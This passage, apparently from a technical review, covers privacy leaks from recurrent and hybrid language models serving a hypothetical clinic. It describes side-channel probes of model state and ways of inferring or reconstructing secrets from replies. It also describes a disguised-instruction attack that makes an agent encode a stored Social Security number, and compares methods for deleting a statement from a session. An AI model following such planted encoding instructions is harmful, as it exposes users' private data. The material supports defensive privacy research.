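Distinguishing four equally common conditions is easier than identifying a rare one among the clinic's patients. Suppose 1 in 100 patients has epilepsy. If an 86% accurate probe spreads its errors evenly over the other three answers, it will wrongly report epilepsy for about 4.7% of people who don't have it. Among 10,000 patients, it would correctly flag 86 and wrongly flag about 460, so only about 16% of flagged patients would have epilepsy. That is still sixteen times the rate among all patients, which could be enough for someone screening many people. A thief who already knows that a patient has either epilepsy or migraine would learn much more from the probe.

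The experiments are also small and simplified. All the people are invented, and the histories containing secrets follow sentence templates, although the test templates differ from the training ones. The longest conversation in the persistence test had fewer than 1,000 tokens, whereas an agent's session can be far longer. The researchers directly probed only models with at most 2 billion parameters. Larger models have larger states, which could retain more of a secret or make it harder to detect from a small sample.

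The attacker must also know the exact model, because the probe depends on where that model stores information in its state. This is a weak obstacle for open-weight models, since the attacker can download the weights and produce as many labelled histories as they like. The probe would probably be less accurate on a private fine-tuned version, but Fu and colleagues did not test this.

### Reading a secret from a chip's power use

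A chip's power draw varies slightly with the numbers it processes, because different numbers make different transistors switch. Fu and colleagues tested whether these variations reveal what is in a recurrent state. They programmed an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, to run part of the calculation that a Qwen layer uses to read its state. The operations and their order were the same for every person, so timing revealed nothing.

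They trained the classifier on power measurements for one group of people and tested it on 64 others. In the control, the chip processed a public state instead of the private one. Random guessing would be right for about 16 of the 64.

| Version of the test | Fact | Private state | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own read calculation | Condition | 51 of 64 | 11 of 64 |
| Each person's own read calculation | Vault word | 49 of 64 | 25 of 64 |
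| Same read calculation for everyone | Condition | 51 of 64 | 18 of 64 |
| Same read calculation for everyone | Vault word | 42 of 64 | 15 of 64 |

The second version exists because reading the state multiplies it by other numbers, which can also depend on the private history. This may be why the first control recovered 25 vault words. With the same multipliers for everyone, the control did no better than guessing, while the classifier still recovered most of the secrets from the private state.

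Accuracy on the vault word was higher here than in the software test, where the probe got 34% to 43% right. The two tests used different people and different parts of the state, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests the state held more information about the vault word than the small software sample revealed.

This attack would be hard to carry out on the clinic. The attacker would need to be next to the device, with measuring equipment attached, and would need to make it repeat the same read many times. In the first version, the test phase alone, including the controls, took 1.6 million power recordings over about an hour and a half. The FPGA also ran slowly and did little else. A graphics processor does many calculations at once, so picking out one read in its power use would probably be much harder.

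### Age from the power use of a shared GPU

On a graphics processor, Fu and colleagues instead used the time at which a job ends. Their model, Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, has many small subnetworks, called experts, and picks six of them for each token in each layer. The recurrent state affects this choice, so the same public message can activate different experts for different users.

The attack runs the victim's session alongside 15 copies of a reference session and sends the same public tokens to all of them. Each expert that the victim's session uses and the reference doesn't adds work. The reference sessions alone activated 1,920 groups of experts over the layers and tokens, and the victims' sessions added between 209 and 465. Over many repetitions, the extra work delayed the end of the job by about a second, which is visible as a later drop in the GPU's power use. The attacker repeats this with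 four references and feeds the results to a model that predicts age.

An ordinary user account could read this power signal. The victim ran in its own partition of an NVIDIA A100, with separate memory and computing resources, but the power reading covers the whole device. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) had already used GPU power and temperature readings, also from an ordinary account, to work out a model's architecture. The same kind of access might therefore help an attacker identify the model before trying to learn about its users.

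The first test is the one that ties the leak to the recurrent state, because only that state came from the private history and everything else came from a shared public text. Age estimates for 60 new authors were off by 7.8 years on average, compared with 11.3 for guessing the median. Reading the expert choices directly in software gave an average error of 7.6 years, so measuring power instead lost little accuracy.

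The second test was closer to a real service. It kept each author's complete session, including the KV cache, and a single ordinary account both sent the public messages and measured the power. The average error rose to 9.6 years, which was still better than 11.3, but the statistical support was weaker. The test also reused the same 60 authors, and part of the signal could have come from the attention layers.

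The attacker in this second test needed unusual access. The service let them add messages to the victim's session, though it returned no replies. They also needed reference sessions, fresh calibration measurements from 24 other authors, and repeated runs on a GPU without much competing work. The schedule for the first test took seven and a half hours, with more than five minutes for each of the 60 people. Even then, the estimated age is often wrong by several years. The clinic's more immediate concern is that a partition did not hide the signal.

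Attention models can also leak private information through shared GPUs. In *SparLeak*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a program on the same unpartitioned GPU as the model and inferred private attributes of users' queries from the memory accesses of sparse attention, with an average success rate of 90.9%.

### Electromagnetic signals from a small computer

Running the model on the clinic's own computer means no other customers share the GPU, but the computer still gives off electromagnetic signals. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded these signals from a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, while it ran Llama-3.2-1B. This is an attention model, so the study is not direct evidence about recurrent states. The researchers held a small magnetic probe against the underside of the circuit board, above the processor, and recorded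 the step in which the model multiplies its last internal vector by a large matrix to score every possible next token.

A classifier could tell with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 health-related and other sensitive words the model was producing. It was trained on about 1,700 recordings of each word, but 250 were enough for 89% accuracy. A second method reconstructed the internal vector and used the model's public weights to rank all 128,256 tokens. It ranked the right token first for 94.3% of recordings of the words it had trained on. For new words, the best version typically ranked the right token 54th and almost never in the top five, so it would narrow down the topic more often than it would identify the word.

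The conditions favoured the attacker because Alhalawani and colleagues fixed the processor's speed and had the software signal when the calculation started. They expect that an attacker could find that moment by matching patterns in the recording and could handle speed changes with better equipment. Hybrid models end with the same kind of multiplication, so they may well leak the words they produce in a similar way.

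The study also reports recovering the key word of the user's prompt in 88.7% of 1,024 cases. But every prompt asked the model to say the word, as in "Say the words 'hello pregnancy'", and the recording was taken just as the model was about to say it. The experiment therefore gives little indication of whether someone with a magnetic probe could recover a word the model never repeats, such as "epilepsy" typed by a patient to a clinic's assistant.

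## Inferring earlier secrets from later outputs

Most people who might learn something about the patient see only what the assistant writes, without access to the saved state or the hardware. They could be a relative who opens the chat the next morning or a car park operator who receives an email about a visit. Some services also return probability scores. In three studies from 2026, researchers inferred secrets from replies that never mentioned them. None of the models in those studies is known to be recurrent, so applying the results to recurrent states requires reasoning from the mechanism.

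### How unrelated replies reveal a secret

A language model computes the probability of each next token from its whole context. If the context includes a diagnosis of epilepsy, the diagnosis can slightly change those probabilities even in a reply about parking. The reply then fits one suspected secret a little better than another. For a reply $y$ and two candidate secrets $s$ and $r$, an observer can measure the difference with a log-likelihood ratio:

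$$\Lambda(y) = \sum_t \log \frac{P(y_t \mid s,\, y_{<t})}{P(y_t \mid r,\, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is token $t$ of the reply and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. A positive result favours $s$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A single reply can favour the wrong candidate, but if $s$ is the true secret, the expected result can't be negative. It is zero only if every possible reply has the same probability under both secrets.

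Suppose each reply favours the true secret by 0.3 nats on average. One reply then gives odds of e^0.3, or about 1.35 to 1, which is little better than a coin toss. The scores of independent replies add up, so twenty replies give an average of 6 nats, or odds of about 400 to 1.

Those odds compare only two candidates. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, and if every wrong PIN trailed the true one by 6 nats, the true PIN would have only about a 4% probability. Raising that to 50% would take a lead of 9.2 nats, or about 31 replies.

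### Asking directly and testing a suspicion

The simplest test is to ask the model for the secret. Ramesh put an invented record in each of 40 conversations with Kimi Linear, added 128 or 1,024 tokens of other text, and then asked for a code from the record. The model returned all 40 codes exactly. Kimi Linear is a hybrid, so the answers may have come from its attention layers rather than its recurrent state.

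A model's refusal to reveal a secret is weak evidence that the secret is safe. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) sent 160 direct requests for a secret number to eight proprietary models. The models refused every time, yet most revealed such numbers through their replies to ordinary requests.

If the service returns probabilities, an observer can test a guess about the earlier text even if the model never outputs the secret. For example, they can enter "The patient's condition is" and check how probable the model makes "epilepsy". Since some words are common anyway, the observer should compare this probability with the one from a session that never contained the diagnosis.

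Ramesh made this comparison on two models without attention layers, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7. After the longest follow-up text tested, an earlier secret was typically still more probable per token than if it had never been in the conversation, by a factor of about 1.7 in Mamba-2 and 2.2 in RWKV-7. This is direct evidence that a purely recurrent model's output probabilities can reveal earlier text. The same kind of scoring can find traces of a statement after an operator has tried to delete it.

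### Secret words in stories

An observer may be able to learn something about a secret just by reading a model's later output. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave each of seven models a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories and guessed which one went with a given word, a test where random guessing would be right half the time. In a harder test, the model read one story and had 20 attempts to name the word.

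| Model | Right story chosen, writer told not to reveal the word | Right story chosen, writer told to avoid anything associated with it | Word named within 20 attempts, first instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79% | 27% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 26% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% | 1 of 30 |
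| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 1 of 30 |

No story contained the secret word. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

Scores well below 50% also reveal the secret. Under the stronger instruction, most models wrote so far from the subject that the reader kept choosing the wrong story. With "patience" as the secret, Claude Opus described a man smashing plates and speeding down a highway. An observer who knows about the instruction can reverse the reader's choice, which turns 25% accuracy into 75%. But the instruction made the exact word much harder to name. Across all seven models, the reader named it in 2 of 210 trials instead of 45.

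Leakage depended on how much freedom the model had in what to write. Short jokes revealed nothing because the models kept returning stock jokes; Claude Opus told the same one for 11 of the 15 secrets. Leakage also depended on model size. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 84%.

The prompts contained little besides the secret and the request. In a long conversation at the clinic, many other topics would also influence the output, so the effect of any one fact should be weaker. However, this test requires no model weights, probabilities or training.

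### Private facts in routine replies

Fairoze and colleagues also used only the text of replies. They gave a public model secrets they had chosen, collected its replies, and trained a smaller model to predict the secret from the text. They then used this classifier to predict the secrets used to generate other replies. The requests to the model were ordinary, such as asking for a list of random numbers.

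With two-digit secrets, the method recovered every test number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it recovered 82% from Claude Opus and 44% from Gemini, compared with 0.01% for guessing. It detected nothing from GPT-5.4 nano or Grok 4.1 Fast at four digits or more. These are the best results from many combinations of requests and classifiers. Every two-digit test number had also appeared in the training data, which makes that result less impressive.

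Avoidance seems to explain much of the leak. A model told to protect the number 4271 tends to produce it less often than chance, and the classifier can learn to detect this shortfall. The models that avoided the secret most also tended to leak most, although this correlation comes mainly from the difference between leaky and resistant models. When Fairoze and colleagues put several numbers of equal length in the context, they could recover the protected one but not the others.

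A test on personal memories is more relevant to the clinic's assistant, because nobody has told the assistant to treat "epilepsy" as a secret code. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections from 15 memories about one invented user, including health and financial events, and had it write routine texts such as work emails. A classifier then predicted whether each memory had been in the context. It flagged about 64% of the memories that were present and 32% of those that were absent. A language model that looked only for explicit mentions did barely better than chance. Because the test used only one user profile, it doesn't show how well the method would work on other people.

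Parts of a reply other than its numbers can also reveal the secret. In another test, Fairoze and colleagues used 178 requests from real users and a one-digit secret, then removed every digit from the replies. A classifier still identified the secret 61% of the time for Claude Opus, compared with 10% for guessing.

The practice stage is affordable. Collecting replies from Claude Opus would cost about $134 for the two-digit attack and about $5,000 for the best four-digit one. The attacker pays this once and can then use the classifier against anyone whose service runs the same model.

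### Making an agent encode a secret

An outsider who can message an assistant can also try to cause a leak. Fairoze and colleagues placed an invented Social Security number in a personal agent's memory file, along with up to 256,000 tokens of other context. They sent the agent a disguised instruction to encode the digits in a harmless-looking feature of its reply, and used reinforcement learning to find wordings that the agent would follow.

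The attack recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Direct requests never worked on either model. During the attack, Claude also wrote the number openly in 69 of 70 trials, which a simple output filter could have caught. Gemini never wrote it openly. These figures measure how well the agents resist hostile instructions, so they are weak evidence of how much an assistant leaks by accident.

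### Recovering a PIN with the model's weights

Someone with the model's weights can calculate the log-likelihoods directly. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the instructions of Qwen3-8B, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for ten random even numbers. They then inserted each candidate PIN into the same instructions and calculated the probability of the observed list with each one.

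From a single list, they could tell which of four PINs was present, if any, 77.2% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Accuracy stayed above 73% after they discarded every list containing the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit.

They applied the same strict filter when testing all 10,000 possible PINs. With about 20 lists for each secret, they recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, and the true PIN was among their top five guesses in 36 cases, which matters if a login allows five attempts. Scoring every PIN on every list would take 200,000 runs of the model per secret, so they used a faster search that fully scored only about 300 candidates. In four of the failures, the true PIN was not among those candidates.

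Other models leaked less. The method recovered one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B. It also worked much less well when a different model scored Qwen's lists, so the observer has to know which model wrote the replies. Bhardwaj and colleagues also assumed that the observer knows the rest of the prompt, which in the clinic's case would mean knowing or approximating the patient's other messages.

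### Reconstructing a whole prompt

An observer with no list of candidate texts has to reconstruct the hidden text. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) reconstructed prompts from replies alone, with access to the model's weights. They trained an encoder to convert a reply into vectors that the original model can process, then had the unchanged model write out the prompt. They first trained the encoder to give similar vectors to different replies to the same prompt, then trained it on pairs of replies and prompts.

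This method recovered 10.4% of user prompts exactly from Llama 2 replies, compared with about 4% for the best alternatives. It captured the meaning more often. For longer system prompts, it recovered only 0.4% exactly, but GPT-4o scored the reconstructions 94 out of 100.

Probabilities reveal much more than the chosen words do. A model computes them from its last internal vector $h$. For any two tokens $i$ and $j$,

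$$\log p_i - \log p_j = (w_i - w_j)^{\top} h$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are fixed weights for the two tokens. Each difference between log-probabilities is therefore one measurement of $h$. If $h$ has 4,000 components, about 4,000 suitable differences contain everything in it, even if the vocabulary is far larger.

In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used this to compress the next-token probabilities at each step. Their method, prompt inversion from logprob sequences (PILS), passes the compressed vectors from up to 64 consecutive steps to a model trained to reconstruct the prompt. The table shows the percentage of prompts recovered exactly.

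| Hidden prompt | Llama 2 Chat, best earlier method | Llama 2 Chat, PILS | Llama 3 Instruct, PILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions like those used in training | 23.4 | 51.1 | 32.6 |
| Requests for code | 16.9 | 60.5 | 21.6 |
| Requests to a chat assistant | 6.6 | 13.0 | 5.1 |

Longer sequences help because a reply often repeats part of its prompt, sometimes only after several words. These results are a poor guide to the clinic's case because the prompt came immediately before the reply in the tests, whereas an answer about parking may never repeat a diagnosis from 24 turns earlier. PILS also did much worse on hidden system messages and transferred poorly to a model from another family.

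### What should carry over to recurrent models

The open-weight models in these five studies of replies and prompts are attention models. The developers of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok don't publish enough detail to classify their models.

The log-likelihood argument applies to any architecture, though, as long as the secret changes later probabilities. The state swaps by Fu and colleagues show that a hybrid's recurrent state can have this effect even when the KV cache comes from a different conversation. In a normal hybrid session, the attention layers can also still access the diagnosis, so the clinic should expect leakage similar to that of an attention model. Fading matters mainly if the model is purely recurrent or the clinic has cleared the KV cache.

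Fading could weaken this kind of attack quickly. If a secret adds a small amount $\delta_i$ to the model's raw score for each token $i$, the average evidence from one output token is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta)$$

where the variance is taken over the model's next-token probabilities. Halving every shift therefore cuts the evidence to a quarter. With a steady gate of 0.999, 37% of a fact's contribution survives 1,000 tokens. If the shifts shrink in proportion, the 0.3 nats per reply in the earlier example become 0.04, and the observer needs about 150 replies instead of 20. After 4,096 tokens they would need more than 70,000.

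A record's effect on the state may fade more slowly in real layers. Ramesh found that in Kimi Linear, the difference a record made to the state typically fell from 31% of the state's size to 4.5% over 4,096 tokens, but in some layers it was still 24%.

How easily a secret leaks probably also depends on what kind of secret it is. Afendulev and colleagues found that the recurrent state of a hybrid influences language and persona but almost never returns an exact item. Topics and tone may therefore leak through it more readily than a PIN, and an agent may not be able to encode a nine-digit number from its recurrent state alone. Holtzman and West suspect that attention makes secrets hard to keep, because a model has to attend to a word to avoid it. If so, recurrent layers may leave a weaker pattern of avoidance. Nobody appears to have tested either idea on a recurrent model.

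Stored checkpoints can give an observer more chances to infer the diagnosis from the model's replies. In a continuing session, each new reply adds text that can further weaken the trace of the diagnosis in the model's state. But if a user can repeatedly regenerate a reply, the service restarts from the same checkpoint each time, and the observer can collect many samples without weakening the trace further. The clinic can make this harder by limiting how often anyone can restart from one checkpoint.

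### Countermeasures

Secrecy instructions have inconsistent effects. On Qwen3-8B, warning the model that an auditor would check for leaks lowered single-list accuracy from 79.2% to 44.0%. On Claude Opus 4.6, Fairoze and colleagues identified 64% of digits under a long, formal confidentiality policy, 43% under the standard instruction, and 5% under a one-line instruction. They trained their classifier only on replies written under the standard instruction, so one trained on replies written under the one-line instruction might do better. The test covered only ten secrets.

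Leaving out the secrecy instruction doesn't reliably prevent leakage either. Without it, the reader in Holtzman and West's test matched the word to the correct one of two stories 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five models tested this way.

An output filter helps prevent explicit disclosure, but the PIN experiment shows that even a strict filter does little against a statistical signal. A filter that blocks every reply close to the secret could also reveal it by leaving a gap in the outputs, as a model can when it avoids a number.

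Withholding probabilities blocks direct scoring through the service and stops PILS, and most users would never notice. The service should also remove or restrict logit bias, which lets users raise the score of a chosen token. Nazir and colleagues explain that if the service reveals only the top token's probability, an attacker can keep raising another token's score until it ranks first, then work out that token's original probability from the size of the boost.

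This protection does not stop text-only attacks, and someone with the weights can compute the probabilities themselves if they can approximate the hidden conversation. An observer can also estimate probabilities by counting words in many replies. If the diagnosis raises the chance of some word from 1% to 2%, reaching odds of 400 to 1 from that word alone would take about 1,500 independent replies.

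Adding randomness also has a limited effect. In tests by Ye and colleagues, raising the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 2.0, which makes word choice more random, lowered the similarity between recovered and original prompts only from 35.4 to 30.1 on a 100-point scale. Bhardwaj and colleagues added noise to the scores of Qwen's number tokens. The attack recovered four of six PINs without noise, one with noise, and none at a higher noise level. But the noisy runs also used less precise model weights, so noise may not explain the whole drop. Protecting a diagnosis would require adding noise to ordinary words as well, and adding the same noise to every token badly damaged the model's predictions. Fresh noise in each reply weakens the evidence without eliminating it, so an observer can compensate by collecting more replies.

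Restricting what the model can write is more promising. Short jokes and lists limited to the numbers 1 to 10 revealed nothing, because the outputs were nearly the same whatever the secret was. The clinic could answer routine questions about parking with fixed text. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend keeping sensitive records out of the context used to write messages to outsiders. For example, the clinic could write a reminder in a new session that contains only the appointment time, so the reminder can't reveal the diagnosis.

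## Removing one statement from a running state

The clinic can keep a diagnosis out of a new session, but a patient may want it removed from a session already under way. Suppose the patient typed "I have epilepsy", asked about parking and appointment times, and then learned that the diagnosis was wrong. The clinic then has to remove that statement and keep everything else. It can find the statement in the transcript, but the recurrent state doesn't store it as a separate entry that can be deleted.

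Most of the direct evidence comes from Ramesh, who compared four ways of removing a statement on Kimi Linear, a hybrid model with 48 billion parameters. Ramesh also ran further checks on four other model families.

### What the edited session should match

Ramesh judges each method against the never-stored state, the state the same model would have had if the conversation had not included the statement. To produce this state, the model processes the later messages again without the statement. Those messages, including the model's own replies, stay word for word the same. The comparison covers everything the model needs to continue: the recurrent state, the convolution history, the KV cache and the position counters.

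A reference is necessary because a correct answer after deletion isn't always a leak. In one test, Ramesh removed a fact about an invented author and asked the model about it. It answered "Hsiao Yun-Hwa identifies as a woman", but it gave the same answer when it had never read the fact. Similarly, the clinic's assistant might suggest epilepsy because the patient later asked about seizures.

Removing a statement can have three different results:

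- The model stops stating the fact when someone asks for it.
- An attacker can no longer detect from the model's outputs that the fact was in the conversation.
- The edited state equals the never-stored state.

If removing the diagnosis leaves the same state as a session in which the patient never typed it, the edited session can reveal no more about the diagnosis than that one. A model that has only stopped naming the diagnosis may still reveal it through its output probabilities, and an attacker who finds nothing in the outputs might find something in the state.

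### Four methods

The clinic could try any of the following:

- Tell the model to forget. The clinic adds a message asking the model to disregard the diagnosis. The model reads this message like any other, and the earlier contents of its state stay in place.
- Mask the statement. The software makes the attention layers ignore the KV cache entries for the statement's tokens. The recurrent state does not change.
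- Subtract a receipt. When the model reads the statement, the software saves the difference that this makes to the recurrent state. Ramesh calls this difference a receipt. If the patient later asks for deletion, the software calculates how subsequent updates have altered the receipt and subtracts the result.
- Replay the conversation. The software loads a checkpoint from before the statement and processes the remaining messages again.

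Running the updates backwards is not a practical alternative. *ReplaySSM* notes that a recurrent update "has no cheap inverse", and reversing the decay also magnifies rounding errors. Going back 4,096 tokens would multiply an existing error by about 60 with a steady gate of 0.999, and by almost 10¹⁸ with a gate of 0.99. Even a perfect reversal would only recover the earlier checkpoint, and the clinic would still have to replay the rest of the conversation.

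### When subtracting a receipt works

Subtraction works perfectly in the earlier two-number example. The diagnosis changed the state from (0, 0) to (5, 0), so the receipt is (5, 0). The parking message's decay of 0.9 shrinks it to (4.5, 0). The appointment message then removes whatever lies along its key, (0.6, 0.8), which changes the receipt to (2.88, −2.16). Subtracting this from the final state gives

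$$(2.64,\ 0.52) - (2.88,\ -2.16) = (-0.24,\ 2.68)$$

which is the never-stored state.

But the example assumes that the parking message writes the same value whether or not the patient has mentioned epilepsy. In a real model, the diagnosis can change how upper layers process a question about parking, since epilepsy may affect whether the patient drives. Suppose the message writes 3 with the diagnosis in the conversation and 2.5 without it. The never-stored state is then (0, 2.5), and subtraction still gives (−0.24, 2.68). The remaining error comes from the diagnosis's effect on the parking message, which the receipt doesn't include.

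To see when this happens in general, write the update as

$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + B_t$$

$A_t$ is the matrix that fades and corrects the old state, and $B_t$ is the new write. For the gated delta rule, $A_t = a_t(I - b_t k_t k_t^{\top})$ and $B_t = b_t k_t v_t^{\top}$. Use a plus sign for the run that contains the statement and a minus sign for the run without it:

$$S_t^+ = A_t^+ S_{t-1}^+ + B_t^+, \qquad S_t^- = A_t^- S_{t-1}^- + B_t^-$$

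Let $D_t = S_t^+ - S_t^-$ be the difference between the two states. Subtracting one equation from the other, then adding and subtracting $A_t^+ S_{t-1}^-$, gives

$$D_t = A_t^+ D_{t-1} + F_t, \qquad F_t = (A_t^+ - A_t^-)\,S_{t-1}^- + (B_t^+ - B_t^-)$$

The first term carries the existing difference forward. $F_t$ is the new difference that arises because the statement changed the update at token $t$. If the statement ends at token $\tau$ and the patient requests deletion at token $T$, repeated substitution gives

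$$D_T = A_T^+ \cdots A_{\tau+1}^+\, D_\tau + \sum_{s=\tau+1}^{T} A_T^+ \cdots A_{s+1}^+\, F_s$$

The software can carry the receipt, $D_\tau$, forward and subtract it, but this removes only the part of the difference before the plus sign. In exact arithmetic, subtraction therefore gives the never-stored state if and only if the carried-forward $F$ terms sum to zero.

Ramesh illustrates this with a state that is a single number. Just after the statement, the state is 2 in the run with the statement and 1 in the run without it, so the receipt is 1. Nothing fades ($A = 1$ in both runs), but the next message adds 1 in the first run and 0 in the second, so the final states are 3 and 1. Subtracting the receipt from 3 gives 2, but the correct state is 1.

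The $F$ terms can cancel each other, so they don't all have to be zero. But checking whether they cancel requires running the conversation without the statement. That run produces the never-stored state, which the clinic could just use.

The result applies only to this way of using a receipt, so other shortcuts may work. It also depends on the memory being shared. In an earlier paper, *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires* (2026), Ramesh studied a memory with separately addressable records and used an algebraic condition to identify when a record could be removed. That condition can't be tested on a recurrent state, because the state has no separate records.

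### How much subtraction misses

How the software carries a receipt forward depends on the update rule. If a layer only adds new associations, the receipt never changes. With decay alone, as in Mamba-2, the software can multiply the receipt by the total decay. A correction step, as in the gated delta rule and KDA, mixes the components of the receipt, so the software also needs the key and write strength of every later token.

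To check the calculation itself, Ramesh forced the run without the statement to use the same later keys, values and gates as the run with it, which made every $F$ term zero. The carried-forward receipt then matched the difference between the runs to within about six parts in a million.

When each of the two runs computed its own keys, values and gates, subtraction usually removed little of the difference between them. In 36 measurements after about 180 later tokens, a statement typically changed the recurrent state by 15.0% of the state's size. Subtracting the carried-forward receipt reduced this to 12.6%. The later words were identical in both runs, but the values the model wrote for them differed by a median of about 25%.

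Longer conversations made subtraction even less useful. After 4,096 tokens, the median difference from the never-stored state was:

| Correction | Difference, as a share of the state's size |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| Subtract the receipt, carried through every update | 4.4% |
| Subtract the receipt, adjusted only for decay | 6.0% |
| Subtract the original receipt unchanged | 27.5% |

The two simpler corrections left the state further from the target than making no correction. However, full subtraction worked in some first recurrent layers, where the inputs for the later text were identical in both runs.

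Replaying part of the later text and then subtracting did not solve the problem either. Replaying the first quarter of the later text left 69% of the original difference, and replaying half left 56%. The text that was not replayed still contributed its own $F$ terms.

### Results on Kimi Linear

The main comparison used the 40 Kimi Linear conversations described earlier, which covered topics such as shipping, laboratories and warehouses. Each conversation contained an invented record with a secret code and three other records to keep.

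Ramesh first asked for the code directly, then ran a candidate-scoring attack, in which the attacker already suspects a particular code. The attacker uses three prompts, one asking for the code, one requesting a lookup and one leaving a sentence to complete. For each prompt, they record the probability the model gives to the suspected code. They then average the log-probabilities and flag the session if the average exceeds a fixed threshold. Ramesh set this threshold using 40 separate conversations without the secret record.

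The table gives the AUC, which measures how well the scores separate edited sessions from never-stored ones. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The probability column compares the code's average probability per token with its probability in the never-stored session.

| Method | Codes returned, of 40 | Probability of the code | AUC | Sessions flagged, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
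| No deletion | 40 | 25.5 times | 1.000 | 40 |
| Tell the model to forget | 33 | 22.7 times | 1.000 | 40 |
| Subtract the receipt | 40 | 24.2 times | 1.000 | 40 |
| Mask the statement | 0 | 1.63 times | 0.740 | 12 |
| Mask and subtract | 0 | 1.02 times | 0.519 | 3 |
| Replay | 0 | The same | 0.500 | 3 |

The attack also flagged three of the 40 never-stored sessions, which sets the false-alarm baseline. Every method preserved all 120 answers about the records the model was supposed to keep.

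Subtraction alone failed because the attention layers could still access the code. In one example about an invented hospital patient, Ramesh set all the recurrent matrices to zero but left the KV cache unchanged, and the model still gave the first token of the patient's ward code a probability of 88%. In a hybrid model, the clinic therefore has to deal with both the recurrent state and the KV cache.

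After masking, the model no longer returned any of the codes, but the attack could still distinguish many masked sessions from sessions in which the code was never stored. Subtracting the receipt as well removed most of this signal. Since the subtraction changed only the recurrent matrices, much of the signal must have come through them.

However, the combination did not restore the state. On average, subtraction left 70% of the difference in the recurrent matrices. A trained probe, such as those used by Fu and colleagues, might find information there that three scoring prompts missed, but Ramesh did not test this.

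The study has other limits. It has a single author, and the main comparison used invented records and one fixed attack. The attacker had to know the right code in advance and needed access to probabilities, so the results don't show that someone could recover an unknown code through ordinary chat. They also don't rule out better attacks, since Ramesh did not test attackers who adapt their prompts or see only the model's text. With 40 conversations, the measured rates are uncertain, and the 95% interval for how often the attack detected masked sessions runs from 5% to 50%.

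The $F$ terms could be larger for a diagnosis than for an arbitrary code, because a diagnosis can influence how the model interprets many later messages, while the code appears in one place and has little to do with the surrounding text. The study doesn't measure this for real medical conversations.

### Why telling a model to forget is unreliable

The instruction in the Kimi test named the record and asked the model to treat it as absent. This instruction lowered the code's probability by only about 13% per token compared with a neutral instruction of the same length.

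Studies of attention models and agents also find that instructions to ignore or forget information are unreliable, although results vary. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, a benchmark of 2,000 multi-turn dialogues, found that advanced models struggled to ignore unwanted information while keeping what was useful. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) reports that agents completely satisfied at most 1.5% of forgetting requests. With two models, agents that kept the full conversation were relatively good at balancing forgetting and remembering, perhaps because they only had to follow an instruction not to use part of it.

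Training a model to follow such requests may change only its output. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) fine-tuned models to reply that they had forgotten certain facts. The models still computed the answer internally and replaced it only in the final layer. A model trained this way could stop naming epilepsy while its internal values still represented the diagnosis.

### What replay does

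Replay was the only method that reached the never-stored state. Ramesh checked replay in 80 conversations, including the 40 used to set the attack's threshold. In every one, all the recurrent, convolution and attention data matched that state exactly, as did the model's scores for every possible next token.

This result is expected because replay performs the same calculation as the reference run. It starts from a checkpoint that the statement could not have affected, then processes the same remaining text. The test mainly confirms that the software restored every part of the state. That matters because failing to restore the convolution history or part of the KV cache could leave traces of the statement.

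For the clinic, replay would involve five steps:

1. Find the statement in the stored conversation.
2. Load the latest complete checkpoint from before it, including the convolution history.
3. Cut the KV cache back to the same point.
4. Process the remaining messages in order, without the statement.
5. Continue from the new state and delete the old state and any checkpoints made after the statement.

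If a later reply, summary or plan repeats the diagnosis, the model will read it again during replay unless the clinic removes that copy too. Replay also doesn't change replies that the diagnosis influenced. For example, if the assistant recommended a taxi because the patient might not be able to drive, that recommendation stays in the conversation.

Some serving software, such as SGLang, already does much of this by going back to a matching checkpoint when the application sends a prompt with the diagnosis removed. The clinic needs a separate deletion procedure if its application continues directly from a saved state or edits the cache in place. It must also have kept the text of the later messages, because it cannot replay them from the state alone.

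Exact equality may be harder to check on a busy server, because servers can produce slightly different numbers when they group requests differently. Ramesh used the same arithmetic and split the text into the same segments in both runs. The clinic could instead run the never-stored conversation twice and check whether the replayed state is further from either result than the two results are from each other.

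Replay can also correct a statement. In one example, an invented patient's record said "Breast cancer" but should have said "Benign breast lump". Masking stopped the model from giving the old answer, but the new answer was not in its state. Ramesh loaded the earlier checkpoint, inserted the correction and replayed 55 tokens, which took 0.16 seconds. The model then gave the new answer. In a further test of 12 corrections, the model returned the new value every time.

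Repeated deletions also worked. For each of six pairs of records, Ramesh deleted one record, added a new one, and then deleted the other record in the pair. Both deletion orders produced states that matched those of conversations built from the surviving records alone.

### Checks on other recurrent models

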